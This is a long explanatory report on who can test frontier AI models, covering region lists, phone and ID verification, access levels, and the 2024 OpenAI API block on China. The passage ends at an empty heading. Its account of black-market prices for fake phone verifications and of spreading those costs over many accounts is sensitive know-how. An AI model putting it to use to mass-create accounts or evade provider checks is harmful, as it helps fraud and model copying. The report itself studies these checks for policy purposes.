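# Who can test frontier AI models: sign-up rules, phone and identity checks, and regional limits on access

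## What a tester needs to reach a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Most people reach such models through an account with the provider, the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Providers decide who may open an account based on factors such as the applicant's country, phone number, identity document and employer. They cite fraud, misuse and legal duties as reasons for these rules. The same rules also determine which outsiders can test the models for safety, though providers probably did not have that effect in mind when they wrote them.

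Suppose a researcher wants to find out when a closed model, one that only its provider can run, helps with things it should refuse. She has written 500 prompts. Some ask for help with fraud or weapons, and others are innocent questions that sound alarming. A model may answer the same prompt differently on a second try, so she wants ten answers to each, which takes 5,000 requests. That is too many to type into a chat window, so she needs the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. She may have to pass as many as six checks to complete the experiment. Not every customer faces all six, and their order varies by provider and product.

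### Six checks

The first requirement is usually to be in a supported region, meaning a country or territory on the provider's list. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* covers its API, and a customer who uses the service from a place not on the list can lose their account. Anthropic's list, *Where can I access Claude?*, is shorter. In April 2026 it lacked thirteen countries that were on OpenAI's list in June, including Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Sudan. A provider can enforce its list by matching a user's IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection, to a place. The address doesn't show the user's citizenship, employer or purpose.

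Even with perfectly accurate location data, a provider must still decide where to draw the boundary. Anthropic's regional policy of late 2026 kept Ukraine on its list of supported countries but excluded five regions, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*. The exclusions follow the regions' administrative borders rather than the front line, so they include the cities of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, which Ukraine holds. Users in Zaporizhzhia lost access to Claude on both mobile and wired connections.

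The researcher also needs a phone. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* explains that customers must enter a code sent to a mobile phone before creating their first API key (the credential that gives their software access), though most ChatGPT users don't have to do this. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* says that logging in to the Claude app requires a number from a supported region. The provider learns the number's country prefix, whether it belongs to a mobile line, and whether it has been used for other accounts. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* sets a limit of three verifications per number. The prefix identifies only the number's country, and the owner may no longer live there.

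Payment card checks have a similar weakness. In 2025 Anthropic told customers whose cards were declined to make sure that their billing address was in a supported location and matched the card's country of origin. These details don't show the provider who will use the account. A researcher who has just moved abroad but still banks at home may also fail the check, even if both countries are supported.

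Some models and features also require an identity document. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* calls for an original, physical, government-issued ID from a supported country and, on request, a selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes much the same procedure, run by an outside firm called Persona, but Anthropic accepts documents "from most countries". Such a document establishes the holder's name, date of birth and issuing state, and the selfie allows a face match. It does not establish what the holder plans to do or, if it is a passport, where the holder lives now.

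A tester's access can also depend on who owns her employer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that companies from restricted regions, including China, kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reports that the version of the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 bars organisations under the direct or indirect majority control of persons from unsupported regions, even if the organisations are registered in a third country. The citizenship and location of the employees make no difference. Company records can show a provider a firm's registration number, address and often its immediate shareholders, but they are much less likely to show who controls those shareholders. A researcher may not know who holds the majority of the firm that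 employs her, so this is the one check she could fail because of a fact she never knew.

Once she passes these checks, she has an account and can start sending the model requests for help with weapons. She must still follow Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new version that also took effect on 12 November. Unlike the earlier checks, this one continues for as long as she uses the service. The provider can see what she sends and how often it breaks the rules, but not why she sends it. Anthropic runs a programme that gives safety researchers free API credits, but its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says that participants get no exemption and that the company enforces the policy as usual once an organisation's rate of violations passes a threshold. It adds that researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic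 employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, and that people who specialise in breaking a model's safeguards can apply to a bug bounty programme, which pays for reported flaws.

Some researchers have asked providers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith under stated rules. This would help testers whose work might break the usage policy, but not people who cannot open an account.

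### Who is left outside

China, Russia and Iran are on neither company's list of supported countries, so people there cannot sign up. Safety researchers in those countries cannot get access through the free-credit programme either, because Anthropic gives no API access where Claude is unavailable.

Other people live in a listed country but lack a phone, card or document that the provider will accept. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts landline or VoIP (internet phone) numbers. Anthropic's *I didn't receive my phone verification code. What should I do?* confirms this for Claude. Neither company accepts a digital ID or a temporary paper one, so someone without a passport who is waiting for a replacement driving licence may have nothing to show. Some people fail verification without learning why. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*,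 a thread on OpenAI's user forum, an independent developer describes uploading an ID and a selfie and seeing the process finish successfully, only to get the status "Identity rejected" with no way to try again. The developer could not use GPT-5 through the API. This is one person's account, and the cause could be anything from a blurred photo to a software fault, but it fits OpenAI's stated rules, under which nobody can manually override a result or give further details of a decision. Those rules also let unverified customers keep the access they already had, so failing verification blocks particular models and features, not the whole account.

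The rules are less clear for citizens of unlisted countries who live elsewhere, such as a Russian researcher in Berlin who has a German address, a German phone and perhaps a German employer. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* reported complaints on Reddit, X and Telegram from users who had verified themselves with Russian documents and then lost their accounts. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*, an article on a small Russian site, argues that Anthropic's policy does not exclude people for citizenship alone, and that a Russian who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company is allowed access. The complaints and this reading of the policy could both be right. A provider may treat a Russian passport as a sign that the user is in Russia, even where the written rule concerns only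 location and ownership, or the banned users may have broken some other rule. OpenAI requires an ID "from one of our supported countries", which seems to count against the researcher in Berlin. A user asked about this situation in *Organization Verification Policy*, another forum thread, but the question does not establish how OpenAI applies the rule.

Nationality became the explicit test once. In June 2026, a US export control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company disabled both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

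Some people excluded by these rules use a shadow API, an unofficial reseller's service that claims to pass requests to a named model but does not document how. This is a poor substitute for official access because testers cannot be sure which model they have tested.

### What outsiders add

An independent tester is a person or organization outside the provider that examines a model for flaws or dangerous abilities. Much of this work is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly. Providers also have red teams, which are better placed in most respects because they know how the company trained the model, can switch off its safeguards, and can start months before release.

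A provider's own testers lack independence. Their employer has a product to sell, and it chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish. An outsider can ask questions the company missed or avoided, publish unwelcome results, and check whether the company's published results hold up. This conflict of interest does not require bad faith by the provider, and it is the same reason firms do not audit their own accounts.

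Outside researchers get less access to models than company researchers do. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reviews how researchers accessed the models they studied in 66 AI safety papers. Of 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used models their company had built. Of 18 papers by academics, only one had that kind of access; ten used models that anyone could download, five used an API, and two combined methods. The sample dates from April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, so the proportions may have changed considerably since. Seven of the study's twelve interviewees, all of them academics, described the availability of models as a main factor in which projects they took on.

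### How much access a test requires

A tester therefore needs more than an account. Bucknall and Trager divided access into five categories, and later discussion draws heavily on their scheme. A researcher may be able to *sample* from a model (send prompts and read the answers), *fine-tune* it (train it further), *inspect* its internals, or *modify* them. The fifth category, *meta*, covers information about the model and related material, including its training data, its architecture, earlier snapshots, and sister models of other sizes.

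Ranking these categories by level of access, and adding a level for models with reduced safeguards, makes it easier to show who can run which test. Fine-tuning is the closest category to that added level in the original scheme, because further training can bring out abilities that the released model does not display.

| Level of access | What the tester gets | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | A window for typing prompts by hand | Exploratory red teaming; proof that a failure can happen |
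| API | Automated prompts in large numbers, sometimes with the probabilities behind each word | Failure rates; comparisons between models, languages or wordings |
| Reduced safeguards | A version with weaker refusals or filters, or permission to fine-tune | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards |
| Internals | A view of the calculations inside the model, sometimes with the power to change them | Why the model gives the answers it gives |
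| Weights | The model's parameters, on the tester's own computers | Most of the above, repeatable for as long as she keeps the file |

Sending the 500 prompts requires the second rung, as does a lot of useful work. Of the six papers in the GovAI sample that relied on an API alone, five were evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Interviewees thought many more evaluations could be done with only prompts and answers, though one, a doctoral student, pointed out that doing enough runs for statistical significance can get expensive.

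Prompts and answers are much weaker evidence of what causes a model's behaviour. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who tried to explain a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback, a common method in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. After publication, the author heard from several credible sources that the developer had not used this method, so the explanation no longer held. The observations were still valid, but the author could not tell from outside what had produced them.

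Research on a model's internals requires the most access. One interviewee said that, at the current level of understanding, "you'd need everything". Partial access may be possible, since a provider could let a researcher run a probe (a small program that learns to predict a property of the model from its inner activity) without showing her the raw numbers. The interviewees disagreed on how much of this access a provider could give before it revealed the model's design.

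Most outsiders cannot get the higher levels of access. In March 2026, Anthropic's programme for researchers covered only the standard models. The company reserved non-public models for a very limited number of testing partners and offered no fine-tuning through its own API.

### Why not test a model that anyone can download?

People can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission for each use. Once the researcher has the file, the six checks no longer apply. She can run her 500 prompts, or 500,000, and then study the model's internal workings. This helps explain why academics in the GovAI sample used downloadable models so often.

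But she learns only about that model. Another developer's closed model has different training data and safeguards, and some of those safeguards may be filters that run only on the provider's servers, which a downloaded file can't reproduce. Her results therefore can't show that the closed model is safe, even if the two models are equally capable.

In 2023, the best open-weight models were also less capable than the best closed ones. One GovAI interviewee studied how models keep track of a name like *x* that stands for some other word. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open-weight models of the time struggled, so there was little point in studying how they did it. That comparison is too old to be a guide to today's open-weight models. But however good they become, somebody still has to test the closed models that people are using.

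### The same rule stops both

OpenAI says it refuses VoIP numbers because fraud and abuse are more common with them. If so, the rule stops some fraudsters, but it also stops honest testers who have only a VoIP number, because the check identifies only the type of number. The usage policy raises the same problem, since a red-teamer's request for weapon instructions can be identical to one from someone who wants the weapon. Similarly, a large batch of automated prompts may be a safety study, or it may be distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

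A provider that loosens a check to admit more testers should expect to admit some abusers too, while tightening it will probably exclude some testers. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many testers and abusers there are, and on how much harm an abuser could do with that particular model. OpenAI gives a reason for its phone number rule but no figures, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the rule is justified.

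Bucknall and Trager suggest softening the conflict by giving deeper access to researchers who have earned more trust and shallower access to a larger number, with nobody getting more than their project requires. A board separate from the company's own research could decide case by case. They admit that someone would have to decide what counts as research and who qualifies for each tier, and that doing so fairly would be difficult. Trust of this kind also normally starts with establishing who a person is and whom they work for, so tiers may not help researchers who are excluded because of their nationality or their employer's shareholders.

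## Phone verification at sign-up

A provider has to tell applicants apart before it can decide how far to trust each one, and a phone number is an easy way to start. At this step, the researcher with 500 prompts only has to receive a code on an accepted type of number from an accepted country. She doesn't have to explain her project or prove her name.

### How the check works

OpenAI waits to ask for a phone number until the user creates their first API key, though it may also ask when someone opens the coding tool Codex in the ChatGPT desktop app. The user picks a country, enters a number and gets a code by SMS. In twelve countries, including India, Nigeria and Ukraine, the code can come through WhatsApp instead. OpenAI doesn't send codes by email or voice call, and it doesn't accept landline, internet or premium-rate numbers. Later API keys on the same account don't require a new code.

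According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, everyone who creates a Claude account must enter a six-digit code from a text message before their first chat. The user must be in a supported location and have a phone number from one. A researcher who has just moved from Shanghai to Berlin and has only a Chinese SIM card therefore can't verify an account, even though she is now in a supported location. She can't change the number on an account after verifying it, so she needs a German number that she expects to keep.

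Anthropic and OpenAI both set a limit of three accounts per phone number. Anthropic will unlink a number from an old account if the user logs in to that account and asks. OpenAI's limit applies to verification for a first API key, and it has a stricter rule for people in thirteen countries who may sign up with a phone number and no email address. The worked examples in OpenAI's *Phone only signups* indicate that a number already used to verify an API key can't open another account this way. Deleting an OpenAI account frees its number after 30 days, unless OpenAI had disabled the account for breaking its rules. A ban therefore seems to use up part of a number's allowance permanently, which makes sense if OpenAI wants bans to be hard to recover from.

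The limit can also block people with reissued phone numbers if a previous owner has already used up the allowance. OpenAI acknowledges this and says there is "no workaround" beyond contacting support or waiting for a system update, which it was aiming to deliver in 2025.

Google is more flexible, at least for ordinary Google accounts. Google's *Verify your account* says Google only sometimes requires a phone check, and users who choose a voice call can give a home number. Google limits how many accounts people can create with each phone number but doesn't publish the limit. If a number fails, Google tells users to try one belonging to a friend or relative, whereas OpenAI tells its users to try another number they control. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* adds that people who decline to verify can keep their account but can't use the features that attract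 the most abuse.

### The price of one more account

Email addresses are almost free, so if providers required nothing else, one person could open thousands of accounts. This would help a spammer or a company that wants to copy a model unnoticed, but a researcher has little use for a second account. Requiring a phone number makes each extra account cost money, which in theory matters only to people who need many of them.

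*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), a ten-month study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues working with Google, is the classic measurement of the black-market price of phone-verified accounts. They bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from merchants and examined a random sample of 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Merchants charged 8.5 to 50 cents per account, ten to a hundred times the price of accounts without phone verification. All of the 2,217 accounts in the first batch worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

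The black-market price of accounts also changed with Google's defences. It fell by 30 to 40% over eight months, while abusers made heavy use of free internet phone numbers. In January Google blocked some of these numbers. It limited the others it knew of, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. The price then returned to its earlier level. When the team bought a second batch of accounts in April, the merchants had mostly switched to other numbers. Thomas and colleagues concluded that a provider can use the black-market price as an early warning that a defence is failing.

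This history helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic refuse internet numbers, and it gives some idea of how such a ban affects honest users. The carrier with the most abuse was an internet phone company, where 41% of sign-ups were legitimate. A complete ban on its numbers would have blocked more abusers than honest users, but still a great many honest users. On the Indian and Indonesian mobile carriers among the eight most abused, between 91% and 99% of sign-ups were legitimate. Google's limit of one account per number was less strict than a ban, and most of those people probably never noticed it. The percentages describe Google's customers from more than a decade ago, so they don't show how many of OpenAI's or Anthropic's applicants are honest, but they do show that a provider can measure this.

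*Identity Amortization* (2026) uses the 2014 prices to examine who pays most per account. It models a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many people. An email account and a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated sign-ups) together cost 0.57 cents. The cheapest phone verification added 14 cents, making a single account about 25 times as expensive.

But an attacker can spread the cost of a number over several accounts. The paper assumes five accounts per number, because 58% of the abusive accounts in the 2014 data belonged to groups of five or more that shared a phone. At the paper's lowest prices, each account then costs the attacker 3.4 cents, while an honest person who needs only one pays 14.6 cents. With a limit of three accounts per number, the attacker would pay about 5.2 cents per account. A lower limit therefore makes attacks more expensive without affecting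 anyone who has their own phone, though it could shut out people who share one.

This model assumes that an honest person pays the going rate for a verification, which is slightly unrealistic. Most people already own a phone, so the check costs them nothing, but someone without an accepted number may have to buy a phone contract or may have no legitimate way to verify.

### What 20,000 accounts would cost

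More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of a fake SMS verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science* in December, introduced the index. The University of Cambridge team identified seventeen vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. According to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the index draws on four of them at any one time and records the price and number of verifications on offer. Its averages give more weight to offers with more stock, according to COTSI's *Methodology*.

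The study covered the year to July 2025. Average prices ranged from 8 cents in Russia to $4.93 in Japan, and the researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID requirements. The table multiplies the published averages by 1,000 accounts, which might be enough for a modest fraud, and by 20,000, which is closer to the scale of a large distillation campaign.

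| Country of the number | Average price per verification | 1,000 accounts | 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 | $1,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 | $2,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 | $5,200 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | $64,800 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | $98,600 |

Russian numbers wouldn't pass at OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company supports Russia, but British and American numbers could. At the American price, 20,000 verifications cost $5,200, a small expense for a company hoping to copy a frontier model. Even the total at the Japanese price might not deter a well-funded company, and an attacker can choose numbers from a cheaper country.

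An honest tester who has no accepted phone number but lives in a supported country can solve the problem by buying a mobile contract and perhaps a handset. She will probably pay more for her one account than the attacker pays for each of his, but the sum is manageable. If she lives in an unsupported country, she can't get an account within the rules at any price, while the attacker can pay to get past the phone check because he is willing to break them.

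The table is only a rough guide to what an attacker would spend on verification. It shows averages across many platforms, and prices vary widely by platform, from a global average of 8 cents for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. COTSI tracks OpenAI, but the Cambridge announcement gives no separate price for it. Sources also differ on the typical price, which is around 50 cents according to COTSI but less than 30 cents according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

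Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a buyer had to pay for every failure at the worse vendor, each working account would cost about $1.24 instead of the US price of 26 cents, and 20,000 accounts would cost nearly $25,000. A very large order might also push up the price. The University of Cambridge reports that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp before national elections, probably because demand rose.

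An attacker would also have to replace accounts that the provider disables after sign-up. If a provider disabled 68% of them in the first month, as Google did in 2014, an attacker who wanted to keep 20,000 running would have to replace 13,600, for another $3,536 at the American price. That rate may be far off for an AI company today, since the provider sees every prompt and may be able to recognise accounts that behave alike. The attacker also has to get past the other checks, including payment and, for some models, an identity document. Paying for requests could easily cost more than the accounts.

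The omitted factors mostly make the attack more expensive, so a lasting account probably costs several times the price of a verification. The cost would have to be much higher still for 20,000 phone numbers to be a serious obstacle to a company with millions to spend. But a 26-cent verification may make spam unprofitable for someone who earns a few cents from each account. The phone check therefore seems much better suited to stopping petty abuse than to stopping distillation.

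Governments can change the price as well. Britain passed a law against SIM farms (large banks of SIM cards that serve this market) in April 2025, but its effect was not yet visible when the Cambridge team published. After Russia banned third-party account registrations, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers as of September 2025 but kept selling those from other countries.

### Who has a phone

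Many people in low- and middle-income countries do not own a mobile phone. GSMA, which represents mobile operators, estimates in *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026) that 84% of women in these countries owned one in 2025, up from 71% in 2017. Women were 7% less likely than men to own one, which implies that about 90% of men did. About 383 million women had no phone, including 160 million in South Asia, which had the widest gender gap, at 15%. Sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest rate of ownership among women, at 72%. The estimates come from a statistical model based on more than 16,000 face-to-face interviews in fourteen countries.

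The gap is wider for smartphones, at 13%, but the 7% figure is the relevant one here because a basic phone can receive a text message. Getting online is a separate obstacle. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that the gap in mobile internet use was 12% and tends to be two to three times as wide in the countryside as in towns. The main barriers people reported were the cost of handsets and a lack of literacy and digital skills.

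The phone check probably doesn't matter much for the people who do safety testing now. Anyone who can write a script that sends 5,000 requests to an API has a computer and an internet connection, and almost certainly a mobile phone. Most of the 383 million women face much larger obstacles than a verification code, so dropping the check would not turn many of them into red-teamers.

The figures matter more for projects that need people from outside the research world, such as a study of whether a model gives safe medical advice to women in rural South Asia. If the study recruited only people who already have accounts, it would miss many of these women. But its organisers could run the prompts through a single API account and show participants the answers, which would take only one accepted phone number.

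Established researchers are likely to have more trouble with the type and origin of their phone number than with lacking a phone. Some have a number from an unsupported country or only an internet number from their employer, and others have a number that someone else used before them. GSMA's survey doesn't measure any of this. OpenAI and Anthropic must have some idea how often their phone checks fail, but their help pages give no figures, and the companies may not know which failed applicants were researchers.

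### What a code proves

Entering the correct code proves that someone could read a message sent to that phone number at that moment. This is useful for counting phone numbers, but it is poor evidence about the person holding the phone.

The link between a phone number and a person is weak. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) studied disposable phone numbers, which let people receive codes without using a personal number. Nearly 80% of the messages it collected contained a one-time code, and the senders included banks, governments, Google and Facebook. The use of these numbers to create fake accounts had grown from thousands of messages a year in 2018 to millions. In the 2014 study, Thomas and colleagues found that abusers typically had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users. A provider that sends a second code later may therefore learn whether the user still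 has access to the number.

A failed check is even harder to interpret, because a fraudster with an overused number and an honest person with a recycled one get the same error. It is therefore sensible to offer another way to verify, and Google has several. Depending on the account, device and region, it may accept a device check, a short selfie video, a government ID or a request to another Google user to vouch for the applicant. The video and the ID reveal more personal information than a phone number does, but vouching does not. Vouching also discourages abuse, because Google may restrict the voucher's account if the new user breaks the rules. A university laboratory could vouch for a visiting researcher this way. Anthropic offers no alternative to the phone code, and OpenAI expressly rules out email and authenticator apps as alternatives for Codex.

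## OpenAI's country list and identity check for API customers

After entering the phone code, the researcher can create her first API key. Her requests must still come from a country on OpenAI's list. For some models, OpenAI may also ask for a passport or a similar document, which must be from a listed country too.

### A list of 188 places

OpenAI's country list for the API had 188 entries in June 2026, including Afghanistan, Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen. Eight of the United Nations' 193 members were absent: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Hong Kong and Macao were also absent. The list included Taiwan, as well as Ukraine "with certain exceptions".

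OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded places, and its country list doesn't explain why some places are missing. US sanctions probably account for some of the omissions but are unlikely to account for all of them, since Google is also an American company and offers its API in Venezuela, which isn't on OpenAI's list.

OpenAI may suspend customers for using the API in an unlisted place or for offering access to someone there. A researcher in Berlin who lets a colleague in Minsk send test prompts through her account puts the account at risk, even if she never leaves Germany. OpenAI also blocks people who pay with a method from an unlisted country. It warns that someone who has used a device in an unlisted place may keep getting the unsupported-country error after returning home, so a Toronto researcher who uses her laptop at a conference in Shanghai could be unable to resume her study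 when she gets back.

Anthropic's and Google's country lists differ from OpenAI's. The table compares OpenAI's list with Anthropic's list for the Claude app, from April 2026, and Google's list for the Gemini API, from June.

| Place | OpenAI API | Claude app | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| DR Congo, Ethiopia, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
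| Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria | No | No | No |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No |
| UN members absent from the list | 8 | 21 | 9 |

The three companies all leave out the same seven UN members but disagree about fourteen others. All three are American, so at least some of these differences must come from the companies' own judgement rather than US law. A researcher in Yangon can use only OpenAI's API and one in Caracas can use only Google's, so neither can compare the three companies' models from home.

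The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's *Where is the Claude API supported?* (2026) gives a separate list for the API, which may differ from the app's. Google tells people in unlisted places to try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, so some of them may still have official access.

### The block of July 2024

For some time OpenAI did little to enforce the list against API customers. ChatGPT was unavailable in mainland China, but many Chinese start-ups built applications on the API anyway, according to Verdict (2024). On 24 June 2024 OpenAI began emailing these users to say that it would take extra measures from 9 July to block API traffic from unsupported regions. Yicai reported that the change covered mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and that the list then had 188 entries, the same number as two years later. Caixin's *OpenAI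 Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) named North Korea, Iran and Russia among the other countries affected.

An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed the plan to Bloomberg, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) described it as enforcement of an existing policy. Chinese competitors, including Alibaba and Zhipu AI, posted notices inviting developers to switch to their products. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported that the block took effect in July as announced and that OpenAI had given no specific reason for it.

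The press coverage is about developers and start-ups and doesn't report how many safety researchers lost access. A laboratory in Beijing that had been testing OpenAI's models through the API would also have lost access.

The measure also caught people who were trying to comply. The Decoder described a developer who received the warning email and tried to block traffic from the regions in question. He used several API keys for different projects and couldn't tell which one was responsible. After repeated inquiries, OpenAI's support team indicated that the requests came from China or Hong Kong. The apparent source was a Cloudflare Worker, a small program that runs on servers in many countries, and it accounted for about 5% of the traffic. This kind of location check identifies where the software runs, which may be far from the user. A tester who sends her 5,000 requests through a cloud service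 could have the same problem.

The block probably did not stop the users OpenAI had most reason to worry about. OpenAI later investigated whether a group linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek had extracted large amounts of data through the API in late 2024, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models*. If so, the group was still using the API months after the block began.

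### The identity check, step by step

In April 2025 OpenAI began to check who was behind its API accounts, through a process called Verified Organization. An "organization" here is the unit that holds an API account, so a developer who works alone has one too. A representative had to show a government ID, as heise online's *AI access only with verification* reported, and the check did not affect models that OpenAI had already released.

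OpenAI's stated reason for the check was that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. It said the check would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) noted that OpenAI had recently announced that it had removed accounts in China and North Korea it believed were being used for surveillance and influence operations. Outlook Business suggested that the check might also deter people from copying models. That seems plausible after the DeepSeek investigation, but OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

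Under OpenAI's rules as of November 2026, a researcher starts the identity check from a prompt in her account. She photographs her ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. The ID can be a passport, driving licence, national ID card, residence permit or employment authorisation card, but it must be valid and show her full name, date of birth and a clear portrait. Persona, which Anthropic also uses, has handled these checks for OpenAI.

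Before OpenAI introduced the ID check, Persona was already screening new OpenAI sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists covering over 220 countries and territories, according to Biometric Update. This screening is separate from checking whether a document is genuine, since someone with a genuine passport can still be on a sanctions list.

OpenAI may also ask for business verification, with or without the ID check. The customer then supplies the organisation's legal name and address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the customer is authorised to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with business registers or tax records and screen the organisation for risk. OpenAI also asks for accurate information about the organisation's activities or its intended use of OpenAI, so a safety laboratory can say that it does safety testing, which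 it cannot do in the ID check.

In 2025 OpenAI warned that some organisations might not qualify for approval. Its current rules include "does not meet current eligibility requirements" as a common reason for refusal but don't list the requirements.

The limit on how many organisations one person can verify has become stricter since the launch. In 2025 one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Now each person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify another may lead to a block. This makes mass sign-up much harder than the phone check does. Someone who wanted 20,000 verified organisations would need about 7,000 phone numbers, at three accounts each, but ID documents from 20,000 different people. The rule also affects legitimate users, since a researcher who works for both a university and a small charity can verify only one of them.

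### Which models need it

OpenAI's current rules don't list the models and features that require verification. The clearest case is the GPT Image models. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Image generation* said developers "may need to complete" the organisation check before using them.

In 2025 the check covered more features. Users in *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quoted help text saying that verification gave access to streaming with the reasoning model o3, where the answer arrives piece by piece as the model writes it. Verification also gave access to reasoning summaries, short accounts of how a model worked towards its answer, for o3 and three related models. In another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a user replied that summaries for GPT-5 models required verification as well.

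Users disagree about whether GPT-5 was open to unverified customers. The title of *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?* implies it was, but one person in the thread turned streaming off and got the same error. In *My API key test Null because I can’t validate org*, someone who tried an unverified account found that the latest reasoning models required verification. OpenAI may have treated accounts differently, since according to the 2025 help text, some organisations might already have access without the check.

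It is also unclear whether GPT-6 models require organisation verification. OpenAI's *Changelog*, its record of API releases, doesn't mention verification in any of its entries for GPT-6 models, and its entry for 8 October 2026 describes a faster mode of GPT-6.1 Sol as available to "all API users". This suggests that unverified customers can use at least some of the newest text models. But the omission is weak evidence, because the changelog doesn't mention verification for the image models either, even though the image guide does.

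OpenAI's specialised models for cybersecurity and biology require separate approval in addition to identity verification. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that in June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its newest model to customers cleared by the US government. The GPT-5.6 family, including the top model, Sol, reached the API on 9 July, and the changelog entry has no mention of government clearance. The restriction on Sol may therefore have lasted only about two weeks, but during that time testers with an approved ID still had to wait if they lacked government clearance.

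### How honest applicants get stuck

In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, Chenchaohsun, a solo developer from Taiwan, described submitting a national ID card in Chinese while his OpenAI account was in English. The system reported an "Identity Mismatch" and locked him out of the process. He changed his account to match the English name on his passport and asked to try again with the passport. A member of OpenAI's support team replied that the system didn't support second attempts and that staff couldn't reset it.

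He suspected that the software had failed to match the two languages, but he couldn't confirm it. If he was right, the fault would affect honest people in any country whose ID cards use a different script. Taiwan is on OpenAI's country list and national ID cards are on its list of accepted documents, so he couldn't have foreseen the problem from the rules.

Limiting retries seems reasonable, because a forger with unlimited attempts could keep adjusting a fake until it passed. But one retry with a different type of document would help a forger only a little, and it would give someone who picked the wrong card a second chance. Chenchaohsun proposed this, along with manual review and a reset tool for support staff. OpenAI's current rules are slightly more flexible than the reply he got, since the customer's notice will explain any available retry or appeal.

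Other users passed the check and still couldn't use the model. In *Unable to Access GPT Image 1 Model Despite Verified Organization*, a customer reported that OpenAI had verified the organisation months earlier. The account had a positive balance and listed the model as available, but every request returned an error that the organisation "must be verified". *Organization verified but require a verification* describes a "Verify" button on the image page that led to a page confirming the organisation was already verified.

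Some of these cases may be delays. According to a reply in *New GPT Image Model in the API*, a new approval takes about 30 minutes to reach an existing API key. A delay that short can't explain a fault that lasted for months. OpenAI now warns that approval for one product doesn't necessarily carry over to another and that some models need a separate review, but a customer who gets the wrong error message can't tell whether a rule or a bug is blocking her.

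People with Russian documents don't know whether to apply. OpenAI gave no answer in *Organization Verification Policy*, the forum thread about Russian IDs. A user there pointed out that Persona's database has a category for Russian internal passports, which suggests that Persona can process them, but OpenAI decides whether to accept them. A Russian researcher in Berlin might do better with a German residence permit, since OpenAI accepts permits and Germany is on the list. This is also uncertain, because OpenAI requires an ID issued by "your country's government" and doesn't specify whether that means the country of citizenship or residence.

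These threads show how the check can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people whose verification works have little reason to post about it. One user in the *New GPT Image Model in the API* thread did say that it took less than a minute. Failure rates for each country and type of document would show whether Chenchaohsun was unlucky or the system works badly for Taiwanese cards in general. OpenAI could calculate these rates, but its verification rules don't include them.

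### Objections to handing over an ID

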